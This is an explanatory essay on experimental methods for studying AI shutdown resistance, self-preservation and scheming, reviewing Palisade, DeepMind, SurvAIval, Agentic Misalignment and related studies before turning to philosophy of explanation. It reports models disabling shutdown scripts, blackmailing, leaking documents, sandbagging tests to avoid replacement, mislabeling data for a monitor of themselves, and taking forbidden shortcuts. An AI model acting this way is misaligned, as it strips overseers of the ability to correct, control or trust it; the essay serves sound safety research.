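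*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that in early tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The prompt contained no instruction to accept the shutdown, so the researchers added "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

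The team later expanded the study to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism, some models disabled it in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%).

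The instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message. This was surprising because OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions, which go in the system prompt, ahead of a user's. Moving the instruction also tested the reason models often gave for ignoring it in the user's message, which was that the developer's instructions came first. If that had been the reason, they should have obeyed once it became a developer's instruction, but they resisted more.

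### Five versions of the same task

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the test and began by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. When Gemini was told to accept shutdown but didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

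The researchers suspected that Gemini failed to identify which of two instructions took priority, solving the problems or accepting the shutdown. To test this, they ran five versions of the task 1,000 times each.

| Version | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user's message warns that a shutdown notice may come and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The message puts accepting shutdown ahead of all other instructions | 100% |
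| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The Google DeepMind team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem. A model that first saved its work or looked at a file failed, even if it then let the machine shut down, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The strict measure makes the three perfect scores more convincing, because a model that always makes the request immediately has no chance to interfere first. A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all thousand about 5% of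 the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had revised their wording while watching Gemini, so the wording might have worked only on that model. They tried it on o3 and o4-mini and found no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, with or without the threat of wiping. Both models also always complied when the shutdown came after the task.

Besides changing the order of priority, the clarified message told the model to keep requesting problems. It included this instruction because Gemini had sometimes responded to the notice by running no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as a failure. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from the added instruction.

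### Two clear instructions with different results

Palisade had clarified its instructions too. In the firmest version, it told the model that it must allow the shutdown and added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite a milder instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

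The difference in measures can't explain why Google DeepMind's wording worked better, because DeepMind used the stricter measure, which makes compliance look worse. The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test, and they worked less well than DeepMind's. The wording therefore matters even when the environment and the measure stay the same.

The opposite swap has produced mixed results. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, put prompts modeled on DeepMind's into Palisade's environment, and sabotage by o4-mini fell from about 15% to zero in 100 runs. But in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that his team had tried DeepMind's exact prompts and that some models still resisted. Both reports could be right, because BlueDot published results for only one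 model, and 100 runs without sabotage can't rule out a rate of 3%.

It isn't obvious why one clear instruction should work better than another. All four Palisade published versions first tell the model to report its answer when it completes the task, then introduce shutdown as an exception. DeepMind's version specifies which command to keep running. Either difference might matter, and so might one that no human reader would notice.

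A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* found a third wording that worked. Companies train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the commenter suspected that the models were acting as if someone were still grading them. The new prompt therefore described a scoring system in which the model earned points for answers until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. The o3 result is the fairest test because the commenter had adjusted the prompt using the other two models. The new prompt also clarified some confusing details of the task, so the scoring system may not explain all of the improvement.

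These results limit what either side can claim. On the interventionist reading, "if shutdown clearly had priority, the models would comply" covers every wording that clearly gives it priority. Palisade's firmest prompt appears to do that, and some models still resisted. The evidence supports the narrower claim that certain wordings stopped the resistance in certain models. Likewise, the 97% figure describes some models under some prompts, and a different wording could lower it a lot.

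### Whether an order removes the reason

The two groups' numbers are compatible, so the dispute is about how to interpret them. The Google DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in this environment, and that the resistance is therefore little evidence that models value their own survival. The team did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, too weak to measure in such a noisy test.

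In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, a project that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, Gerson and Aditya (2026) turned this reasoning into a general rule. They argue that if clarifying a task's priorities eliminates a behavior, the behavior was probably an artifact of unclear instructions. Palisade's test is one of their examples. They report that resistance vanished once the instructions were clear, but they omit the clear instructions under which models still resisted.

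Critics who commented on the DeepMind post objected to the inference itself. A model might see that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and so have a reason to resist, but still comply because it gives more weight to a direct order. The order would then stop the resistance without removing the reason for it. One critic predicted that the order would not prevent other unwanted actions that help with the task, because each would need its own order.

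One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of resistance. A model might resist because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or it might try to keep itself running whatever the task. The author thought the first kind and a tendency to follow instructions were enough to explain the results, so the test provided no evidence of the second. The critic considered the first kind worrying in itself. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody shuts the model down, so a model that works this out afresh each time will often have a reason to resist, even if it has no lasting wish to survive.

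If developers can reliably set a model's priorities in plain language, models resisting shutdown to finish a task is a manageable problem. Palisade's results with its firmest prompt are a reason to doubt that they can, at least with the models of 2025.

Palisade doesn't defend the survival explanation. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that his team's original hypothesis was a strong drive to complete tasks, a possibility DeepMind left out when it considered only survival and confusion. He thinks the models usually understand the instruction to allow the shutdown but disregard it. Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control* (2025) similarly says that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. In its 2025 post, however, the team treated a survival drive as one possibility and interpreted one of its experiments as a sign of "survival-oriented behavior" in some circumstances.

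### What the edits can tell apart

There are at least three explanations to compare. The model may be confused about its priorities, it may understand them but put the task first, or it may avoid shutdown for its own sake. The table shows roughly what we would expect under each explanation.

| Edit | Confused | Puts the task first | Avoids shutdown for its own sake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
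| Shut down after the task | Complies | Complies | Resists | All three models complied |
| Give shutdown clear priority | Complies | Complies if the order outweighs the task | Complies if the order outweighs survival | Depended on the wording and the model |
| Say the model will never run again | Little change | Little change | Resists more | Resistance rose in Palisade's tests |

The first edit is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because it adds no new instruction that could override such a drive. It can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a model that has finished its task has no reason to resist shutdown under either.

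Compliance after the second edit doesn't favor any of the three explanations, but resistance despite a clear order makes confusion less likely. Palisade has some further evidence against confusion. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to repeat their instructions and describe what they had done. Some accurately copied the instruction to allow shutdown, then reported doing the opposite. These models could evidently read the instruction, though answers given afterward don't show how it affected their behavior at the time.

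The third edit seems to have given conflicting results, possibly because the two studies added it to different prompts. Palisade used its baseline prompt and told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again if the computer shut down. Every model tested resisted substantially more. DeepMind added a threat to wipe the model to the clarified instructions, and the threat had no effect. No model resisted under those instructions even without the threat, so the instructions could have hidden the threat's effect.

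This is a two-by-two factorial design that varies whether shutdown has clear priority and whether the model faces wiping. DeepMind reported three of the four combinations for Gemini. The missing one adds the threat of wiping to the instructions under which Gemini complied 84% of the time. If compliance there fell to 60%, we would know that the clear order had been masking an effect of the threat. If it stayed at 84%, the case against a survival drive would be much stronger.

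Even a fall to 60% wouldn't prove that the model wanted to survive. Palisade called its own threat particularly unrealistic and thought models probably recognized the situation as fictional. If so, the models may have been acting out a familiar story about a machine that refuses to die. Aditya and Gerson report in *Why Did My Model Do That?* that editing prompts was by far their most effective way to test explanations, but warn that it's hard to know what an edit has changed.

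### Separating the task from the model

A better edit would separate the model's survival from the completion of its task. In one version, the notice could announce that a different computer, which holds the remaining problems, is about to shut down while the model's own machine keeps running. In the other, the model's machine would shut down but another model would finish the problems. A model that puts the task first should interfere only in the first version, while one that avoids shutdown for its own sake should interfere only in the second.

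In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind in a larger study of newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They wrote matched pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but differ in who or what it would harm. In one scenario, the agent labels transcripts as deceptive or honest to train a monitoring tool. Agents mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the tool would monitor the agent itself, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The labeling task is the same either way, so a drive to complete it can't easily explain the difference.

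Other pairs of scenarios suggest that the models were protecting the work. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool, agents resisted in 64% of runs, and in 51% when it threatened the agent itself. A researcher who saw only the scenario that threatened the agent could easily have mistaken the 51% for self-preservation.

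Two versions of a scenario can also differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. This may be self-protection, but the agents could also have taken the threat as a sign that the tester wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya found a similar misunderstanding when they told the model DeepSeek R1 that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. In its reasoning, R1 often interpreted this as a request to do badly. The researchers then removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the document, and moved the policy into a log of past changes, with a note that it still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. R1's rate of low scores fell from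 about 60% to 4%, even without an instruction to do its best.

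## Varying the pressures in agent scenarios

The shutdown tests gave an agent a short task with one obvious decision. Other studies put agents into longer stories, where they read a company's files, talk to simulated people and learn partway through that something is about to happen to them. Researchers then run scenario ablations, in which they remove or weaken one element of the story, such as a threat to replace the agent, to see whether the behavior depends on it.

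### One change alters the whole run

A small edit to a scenario can change everything that comes after it, whereas an edit to a sentence in a single prompt leaves the rest of the prompt as it was. In one story from SurvAIval, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues behind the pairs of scenarios in the previous section, a hospital pharmacy agent discovers a fault in its own dose checks. In one version, reporting the fault leads to the agent's permanent deletion, and in another it leads only to restrictions. An agent that reads about deletion may ask a different question, get a different answer and run a different tool, so after ten turns the two transcripts may have little in common. The comparison is still sound, because the edit caused all these differences, but it measures the edit's total effect and can't show which step mattered. A run of 20 turns also counts as only one observation.

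The simulator can also affect the agent's behavior. If the model playing the human sounds more anxious when its script mentions deletion, the agent may be responding to the anxiety. Zhang and colleagues limit this by having the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, play the human and the environment for every agent. In the hand-written scenarios, the human also says nothing more after handing over the decision. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used no simulator and gave agents working files and programs.

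An agent may also never come across the edited element. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 runs in which an agent took a shortcut, usually a forbidden one, to finish its task. In 69 of them, the agent had first opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. Researchers can measure the policy's effect by comparing all the runs of one version with all the runs of the other. It would be a mistake to compare runs in which the agent opened the policy with runs in which it didn't, because the agent may be more likely to open policies when it is already being careful.

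### Saying it's a test and being told it's a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known studies of this kind, tested 16 models in fictional companies, where some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. The researchers varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the model faced a threat of replacement. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the threat alone produced harmful actions, and the goal conflict alone led models to leak documents.

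So neither ingredient is necessary, much as neither cue was necessary for the invented budget reviewer that approved when it saw either one. Removing only the threat from the full scenario could leave much of the behavior in place and make the threat look unimportant. To measure how the two ingredients combine, we need the rate of the behavior with both, with each alone, and with neither.

In the same study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The researchers sorted the samples by what the model said and didn't set what it believed, so anything that varied between samples could have affected both the statement and the action. The comparison therefore doesn't show that convincing the model it was being tested would cut blackmail from 55% to 6.5%.

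The following invented numbers show how large a gap this can produce.

| Kind of run | Share of runs | Says the situation is real | Blackmails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Careful | 50% | 10% | 1% |

In this example, the model's statement has no effect on its action, because hasty runs lead to blackmail 60% of the time and other runs 1% of the time, whatever the model says. But nine in ten of the runs that say "real" are hasty, so their blackmail rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 54%. Only one in ten of the runs that say "test" are hasty, so their rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 7%. Making every run say "test" would leave the overall rate at about 30%. In Pearl's notation, splitting the runs by statement estimates P(blackmail | says "test"), while the conclusion that saying "test" reduces blackmail is about P(blackmail | do(says "test")).

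One way to intervene is to write the statement into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results. One team found that the statement had little effect on open models' benchmark behavior. Two other teams found that such statements made models safer. They raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate in one case and reduced covert actions in the other.

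Another way is to tell the model that it's being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this and also sorted responses by whether they mentioned a test. Responses that mentioned one were somewhat less biased than the others, but adding a note about the test to every prompt greatly reduced bias. Sorting responses can therefore understate the effect of telling a model about a test, as well as overstate it. The note also said that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior", which may encourage good behavior in itself, apart from changing whether the model believes it's being tested.

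In SurvAIval, a similar announcement reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B described the episode as a probable test in at least 95% of their saved reasoning, but Kimi K3 still showed self-preservation in 29% of those episodes and Qwen3.8-27B in 48%. Evidently, describing an episode as a test isn't enough to prevent the behavior in these models.

### Eight pressures, lowered one at a time

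Zhang and colleagues built SurvAIval because earlier studies had each varied only a few pressures, in different settings. In every scenario, an agent must make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The benchmark has 46 base scenarios with all eight pressures set high. The researchers wrote 12 of these by hand and made eight variants of each, lowering a different pressure in each variant. These 96 variants bring the total to 142 scenarios.

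Self-preservation here means any action that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. A judge model checks the conversation for self-preservation, and fixed rules check the log of the agent's tool use for the step the human needed. If the judge finds self-preservation and the step didn't happen, the episode counts as outcome-blocking. The log is needed because in 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did.

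Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows what happened in the 12 hand-written scenarios when the researchers lowered each pressure. With all the pressures high, 24% of episodes were outcome-blocking. In 10% of episodes, the agent showed self-preservation and cited its own fate, and in 12% it showed self-preservation and cited the task. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

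| Pressure | Lowered version | Outcome-blocking | Cites own fate | Cites task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Risk to the work | The work is covered without the agent | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| Need to act | The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| Autonomy | The agent gets more step-by-step direction | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| Human's acceptance of risk | The human puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
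| Realism | The story exaggerates the consequences into a disaster | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| Agent's value | A better successor is ready | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| Lack of review | An outside reviewer gets the full log | −4 | 0 | −3 |

Replacing deletion with restriction cut outcome-blocking self-preservation from 24% to 12%. The next five changes also reduced it significantly, but the last two didn't. Only lowering the stakes significantly reduced the cases where agents cited their own fate. Covering the work, giving more direction or having the human put people first halved the cases where they cited the task.

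This pattern is better evidence about motives than the stated reasons alone, because the reasons changed with the pressures one would expect to affect them. But some of this change is automatic, since an agent that no longer faces deletion has less to say about its own fate. Agents' explanations to the human are also incomplete. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, but told the human so in only 17 of those 35.

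We shouldn't read the table as a ranking of the pressures in general. Lowering the stakes took several edits, because the agent's fate appeared in the story, a tool's description and the tool's output, while lowering some other pressures took only one sentence. A milder restriction or a more impressive successor might have changed the order. The 95% interval for the stakes effect, a fall of 8 to 17 points, comes from about 500 episodes but only 12 scenarios with similar plots. As with templates, the interval for scenarios in general would be wider.

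The eight reductions add up to 57 points, but there were only 24 points to remove, so their effects in percentage points can't simply add. Perhaps some pressures work only in combination, so that removing any one of them stops the same episodes. Or each change may remove a fraction of whatever behavior the others leave. SurvAIval can't distinguish these possibilities because it never lowers two pressures at once.

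The effects also varied widely between models. With lower stakes, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome 39 points less often. None of the eight changes made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the average effects would be of little help to someone trying to make Gemini safer.

### Changing who bears the cost

Lowering the stakes changes how much the agent could lose, but it can also make the situation less dramatic. The matched pairs in the previous section avoid this problem because they change only the party affected by the decision. Agents that are protecting themselves should resist more often when the decision affects them, while agents that are protecting the work or other people should resist equally often in either case.

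The clearest example is the tool for detecting deception. Agents mislabeled transcripts in 21% of episodes when the tool would monitor them and in 7% when it would monitor someone else. Ordinary labeling mistakes and any reluctance to help monitor anyone account for the 7%. The 14-point difference is linked to the agent itself being monitored, and it remained significant when Zhang and colleagues compared the versions within each model (p = 0.004).

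In the pair where a cost cut threatened either the agent or an ordinary tool, agents instead resisted more often on behalf of the tool, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.07). With only four pairs, each built around a single situation, we can say that agents sometimes protect themselves and sometimes other things, but not which is more common.

### Goals that the prompt supplies

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in 400 scenarios written by language models. The scenarios crossed two factors. One was pressure, such as a warning that the agent would lose its contract if it found no serious security problems. The other was a long-term goal in the agent's instructions.

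The judge labeled 22% to 32% of runs as scheming, depending on the model, when the scenario included neither pressure nor the goal. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. The goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the five models, and adding pressure as well made little further difference.

The goal has a very large effect, but there are three reasons to interpret that effect carefully. First, some of the goals are themselves instructions to misbehave. In the published example, the prompt tells a bank's security auditor to gain lasting access to the bank's systems and make itself hard to remove, so an agent that does this is partly following instructions.

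The second reason is how the scenarios were chosen. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when the scenario included both the goal and a hint about pursuing it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this kind of problem circular analysis. If researchers adjust a scenario until a behavior appears and then remove one ingredient, the behavior's rate will tend to fall whichever ingredient they remove, because they had picked a version with an unusually high rate.

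Finally, the judge may be too quick to label runs as scheming. Ruan and colleagues checked it against human labels and reported 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. All three figures can be true only if the judge flagged every run, including the 17% that people considered innocent. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize an innocent run. The judge also sees the agent's instructions, so a suspicious goal in them could make ordinary actions look worse.

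Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, took more care over selection. They varied 12 factors independently in 11 environments, three of them adapted from *Agentic Misalignment*, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. While adjusting the environments to make misbehavior common enough to study, they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors, so that no single combination had an advantage. They then fitted the formula

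P(misbehavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

where b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. In this formula, a factor multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same amount wherever the rate starts. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Giving the agent a goal had a much smaller effect in this study than in SchemeArena. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that goals such as "global coordination" multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. In SchemeArena, the odds rose at least sixfold in the four models mentioned above. The harmful content of SchemeArena's goals probably explains much of the difference. Giving both kinds of goal to the same agents would test this.

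### When the scenario leaves only a harmful option

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies relevant to the risk of people losing control of AI systems. They criticize *Agentic Misalignment* for making harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model in that position may be using the only available means to solve the problem it faces, in which case its choice would reveal little about any tendency to protect itself. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk.

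Researchers can test this with an ablation that adds an acceptable way out. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an earlier study in which ten models faced the blackmail scenario with and without a channel for reporting their concerns. The rate of harmful actions was 38.73% without the channel and 1.21% with it. This strongly supports the criticism, since nearly all the harmful behavior depended on the lack of another outlet. It doesn't rule out self-preservation, though, because a model that reports a plan to replace it may still be trying to stop the replacement by acceptable means.

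Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the opposite test by starting with an honest route and then blocking it. Their seven workplace tasks each had an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Even then, an agent could always report that it couldn't finish. In the cloud credits task, GPT-5.5 did this, while GLM-5.1 took the credits.

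They also tested whether agents would still take the shortcut when it wasn't useful. When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, agents used it 7.6 points less often than when it was permitted and useful. Together, these two ablations suggest that agents took shortcuts mostly to complete the task, not simply because shortcuts were available.

A reporting channel adds an option, but it also suggests that someone cares about the problem and would rather hear about it. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, a way to report the blocked procedure cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4, but so did a reminder of the policy. Gomez separated these influences in coding tasks with faulty tests, where agents might cheat to pass. Cheating fell from 23.6% to 15.0% with a reporting channel, to 9.7% with a written policy against cheating, and to 5.3% with both. A channel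 for reporting unrelated faults would be a useful placebo. If it reduced cheating as much as the real channel, the option to report the faulty tests couldn't explain the reduction.

### Why studies disagree about the same pressure

Threatening an agent with deletion has had very different effects across experiments. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) generally found little scheming in realistic scenarios. But Zhang and colleagues report that, under one modified system prompt, removing a deletion threat nearly eliminated scheming by Gemini 3 Pro. In SurvAIval, replacing the threat of deletion with one of restriction halved outcome-blocking self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that telling agents they faced permanent termination had no clear effect.

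Some of this disagreement may be due to sample size. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues started from a rate of about 2%, with 210 runs of each version. Reliably detecting a doubling to 4% would take about 1,100 runs of each, so their result doesn't rule out that the threat doubles the rate. That 2-point increase would be roughly the same relative increase as SurvAIval's 12 points.

The choice of models also matters. Two Gemini models produced two thirds of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which barely responded to lower stakes in SurvAIval either, so the two studies agree on that model. SurvAIval also replaced one bad outcome with a milder one, while *Instrumental Choices* added a termination notice to a task that the prompt already described as critical. The behaviors differed too, since scheming has to be covert, while a shortcut or an open refusal does not.

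Results on oversight also differ between studies. Hopman and colleagues found that telling an agent that the user would later read its spreadsheet raised scheming by up to 25 points in one model with one prompt. In SurvAIval, sending the full log to an outside reviewer had no significant effect.

A shared factorial design could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers would run the same models through the same scenarios with every combination of factors such as a deletion threat, a goal conflict and an acceptable way out. If the threat mattered only when there was no way out, or only under Hopman's modified prompt, they would see it in the interactions. Järviniemi and colleagues have come closest to such a design, and they found that the direction of the threat's effect varied more between models and environments than the direction of a goal conflict's effect. That suggests much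 of the disagreement is real variation and would remain if every study used the same method. Järviniemi and colleagues' main formula leaves out interactions, but they varied the factors independently, so the interactions could be estimated from their data.

Researchers would have to choose a scale before looking for interactions. In Gomez's experiment, the channel cut cheating by 8.6 points without the policy and by 4.4 points with it, which looks like an interaction. But the channel alone reduced the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1, and the policy alone by a factor of 4.1. Multiplying the two gives 8.8, close to the 9.2 measured for both together, so there is hardly any interaction on the odds scale.

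Even a shared design wouldn't settle disagreements about what to count. SurvAIval counts an agent as showing self-preservation if it openly argues against its deletion and then complies, but that agent isn't scheming and hasn't taken a shortcut. Scoring the same runs for self-preservation, scheming and shortcuts would show how often the three definitions give different results. Researchers could start with published transcripts, without running new experiments.

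## Judging whether the results explain the behavior

Researchers could use the shared design just described to measure how often each model misbehaves under every combination of threat, goal conflict and way out. They could predict a great deal from these rates, but they still wouldn't know why a threat of deletion has any effect on a language model. Whether the rates explain the behavior or only describe it depends on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

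### Explaining without a mechanism

For interventionists such as Woodward, the list can explain the behavior even if it describes no mechanism, because it shows what would have happened under other conditions. Woodward applied this account to brain science in *Explanation in Neurobiology* (2014). One of his examples is a type of computer model that retrieves a whole memory from part of it. Such models leave out most of what biologists know about neurons, but Woodward holds that they can still explain memory if they correctly capture what depends on what in the brain.

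The philosopher Michael Rescorla took the same view of psychology in 2018, using models of perception as his main example. Suppose you see a round patch that is brighter at the top. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and the shading fits both equally well, the chance that it's a bump is the chance that the light comes from above. Someone who expects light from above 90% of the time should usually see a bump. The model also predicts what happens if that expectation changes, and psychologists have changed it by giving people new experience. Rescorla considers this an explanation of what a person sees, even though the model includes no neurons.

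Experiments on prompts produce the same type of result. Renaming max and min to a and b nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake about the range, so we know how its answer depended on the names. By Woodward's and Rescorla's standard, the names help explain that answer.

More detail doesn't always make an explanation better. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, points out that we can explain how a program works without describing the electrons in the processor. Their movements carry out every step of the program, but describing them would hide the regularities that make the program's behavior predictable.

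### The balloon and the gas law

Woodward and Rescorla argued against mechanists, who explain a system's behavior by showing how its parts produce it. They objected that mechanists must reject good explanations, such as those that use the ideal gas law. Siegel and Craver (2023) reply in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that this objection conflates two questions.

A phenomenological law states a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it. Mechanists and interventionists agree that some of these laws, such as the rule that storms follow a falling barometer, explain nothing.

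The ideal gas law is different, because its variables include real causes:

pV = nRT

The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. If the pressure stays the same, heating a gas from 300 to 330 kelvins makes it expand by 10%. Suppose Anna warms a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Siegel and Craver agree with Woodward that the law helps explain the pop, because it shows how the volume would have differed if she had left the balloon alone. They call this an etiological explanation, one that cites something in the event's causal history.

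But the same law can't explain why gases expand when heated. It only restates that fact more precisely, like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. For that, we need a constitutive explanation, which describes the system's parts (here, the gas molecules) and how they work together. Siegel and Craver require such an explanation to include some details of the mechanism, but not all of them.

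The same distinction works well for language models. "Why did Gemma give the wrong range in this response?" has an etiological answer: someone had named a parameter max. "Why do names like max lead Gemma to give the wrong range?" is a question about the regularity itself, and testing more names would only describe that regularity better. A constitutive answer would have to describe what happens inside Gemma between reading the name and writing the range.

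This makes the philosophical dispute narrower than it first appears. Mechanists such as Craver accept Woodward's account of causes, and Siegel and Craver want to add constitutive explanation to it. Woodward doubts that their approach suits every system. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, he associates mechanisms with finely tuned organization and with modularity, which roughly means that one can change a part without disrupting how the others work. We cannot assume that a neural network is modular in this sense.

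### Two uses of Marr's levels

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, offer a different defense of input experiments. They argue that researchers who dismiss prompting are confusing prompt engineering, the search for whichever prompt works best, with prompt science, which uses prompts to discover and test regularities in a model's behavior. In their view, changing a prompt and changing a model's activations are both causal interventions, at different levels of the system.

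To describe what each method can teach us, they borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr:

- The *computational* level covers what a system does and why.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how it does this, including what information it represents and what steps it follows.
- The *implementation* level covers how something physical carries out those steps.

Holtzman and Tan think prompting works best at the computational level, work on internals works best at the implementation level, and the two meet at the algorithmic level. Their example for prompting is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 much better than other shifts. Those three are common on the internet, which suggests the model learned them from its training data. This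 goes beyond describing the pattern, because it traces the pattern to the model's history. Siegel and Craver also allow for historical explanations like this, since one can explain what a kidney does by how its parts work or by how it evolved.

Their example for internals is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers took apart a small network trained on sums of this type and found that it treated numbers as angles on a circle. It combined them using trigonometric identities such as

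cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Later studies found that networks can learn more than one method for these sums. Two networks that get every sum right look identical to anyone who sees only their answers, even if they use different methods.

Marr's levels don't settle whether prompting explains behavior, though. Siegel and Craver read Marr as using the computational level mainly to state exactly what needs explaining. On that reading, a method that works well at the computational level is good at describing what needs explaining. The levels also don't match the methods as neatly as Holtzman and Tan suggest. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, place work on a model's internals at the algorithmic level, because it aims to find the steps of a computation and ignores engineering details. Yao counts a model's architecture as algorithmic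 and its hardware and training settings as implementation.

Holtzman and Tan are right that a controlled prompt experiment is a causal experiment and deserves the same respect as any other, but that doesn't mean it can answer every causal question about the model. Changing the input shows how the input affects the output. Working out how the model gets from one to the other usually requires more assumptions.

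### Whether the case against benchmarks covers edits

Millière and Buckner think that intervening on a model's internals is a more promising way to understand it than "merely behavioral benchmarking". They worry that a high benchmark score can have a mundane explanation. In Part II of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they discuss tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children, but when Tomer Ullman made small changes to the test stories, performance dropped sharply. The original stories came from well-known psychology tests, so the model might have learned the answers from its training data.

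Part of this criticism doesn't apply to controlled edits, because a set of controlled edits exposed the problem. The HANS sentences also exposed it in BERT.

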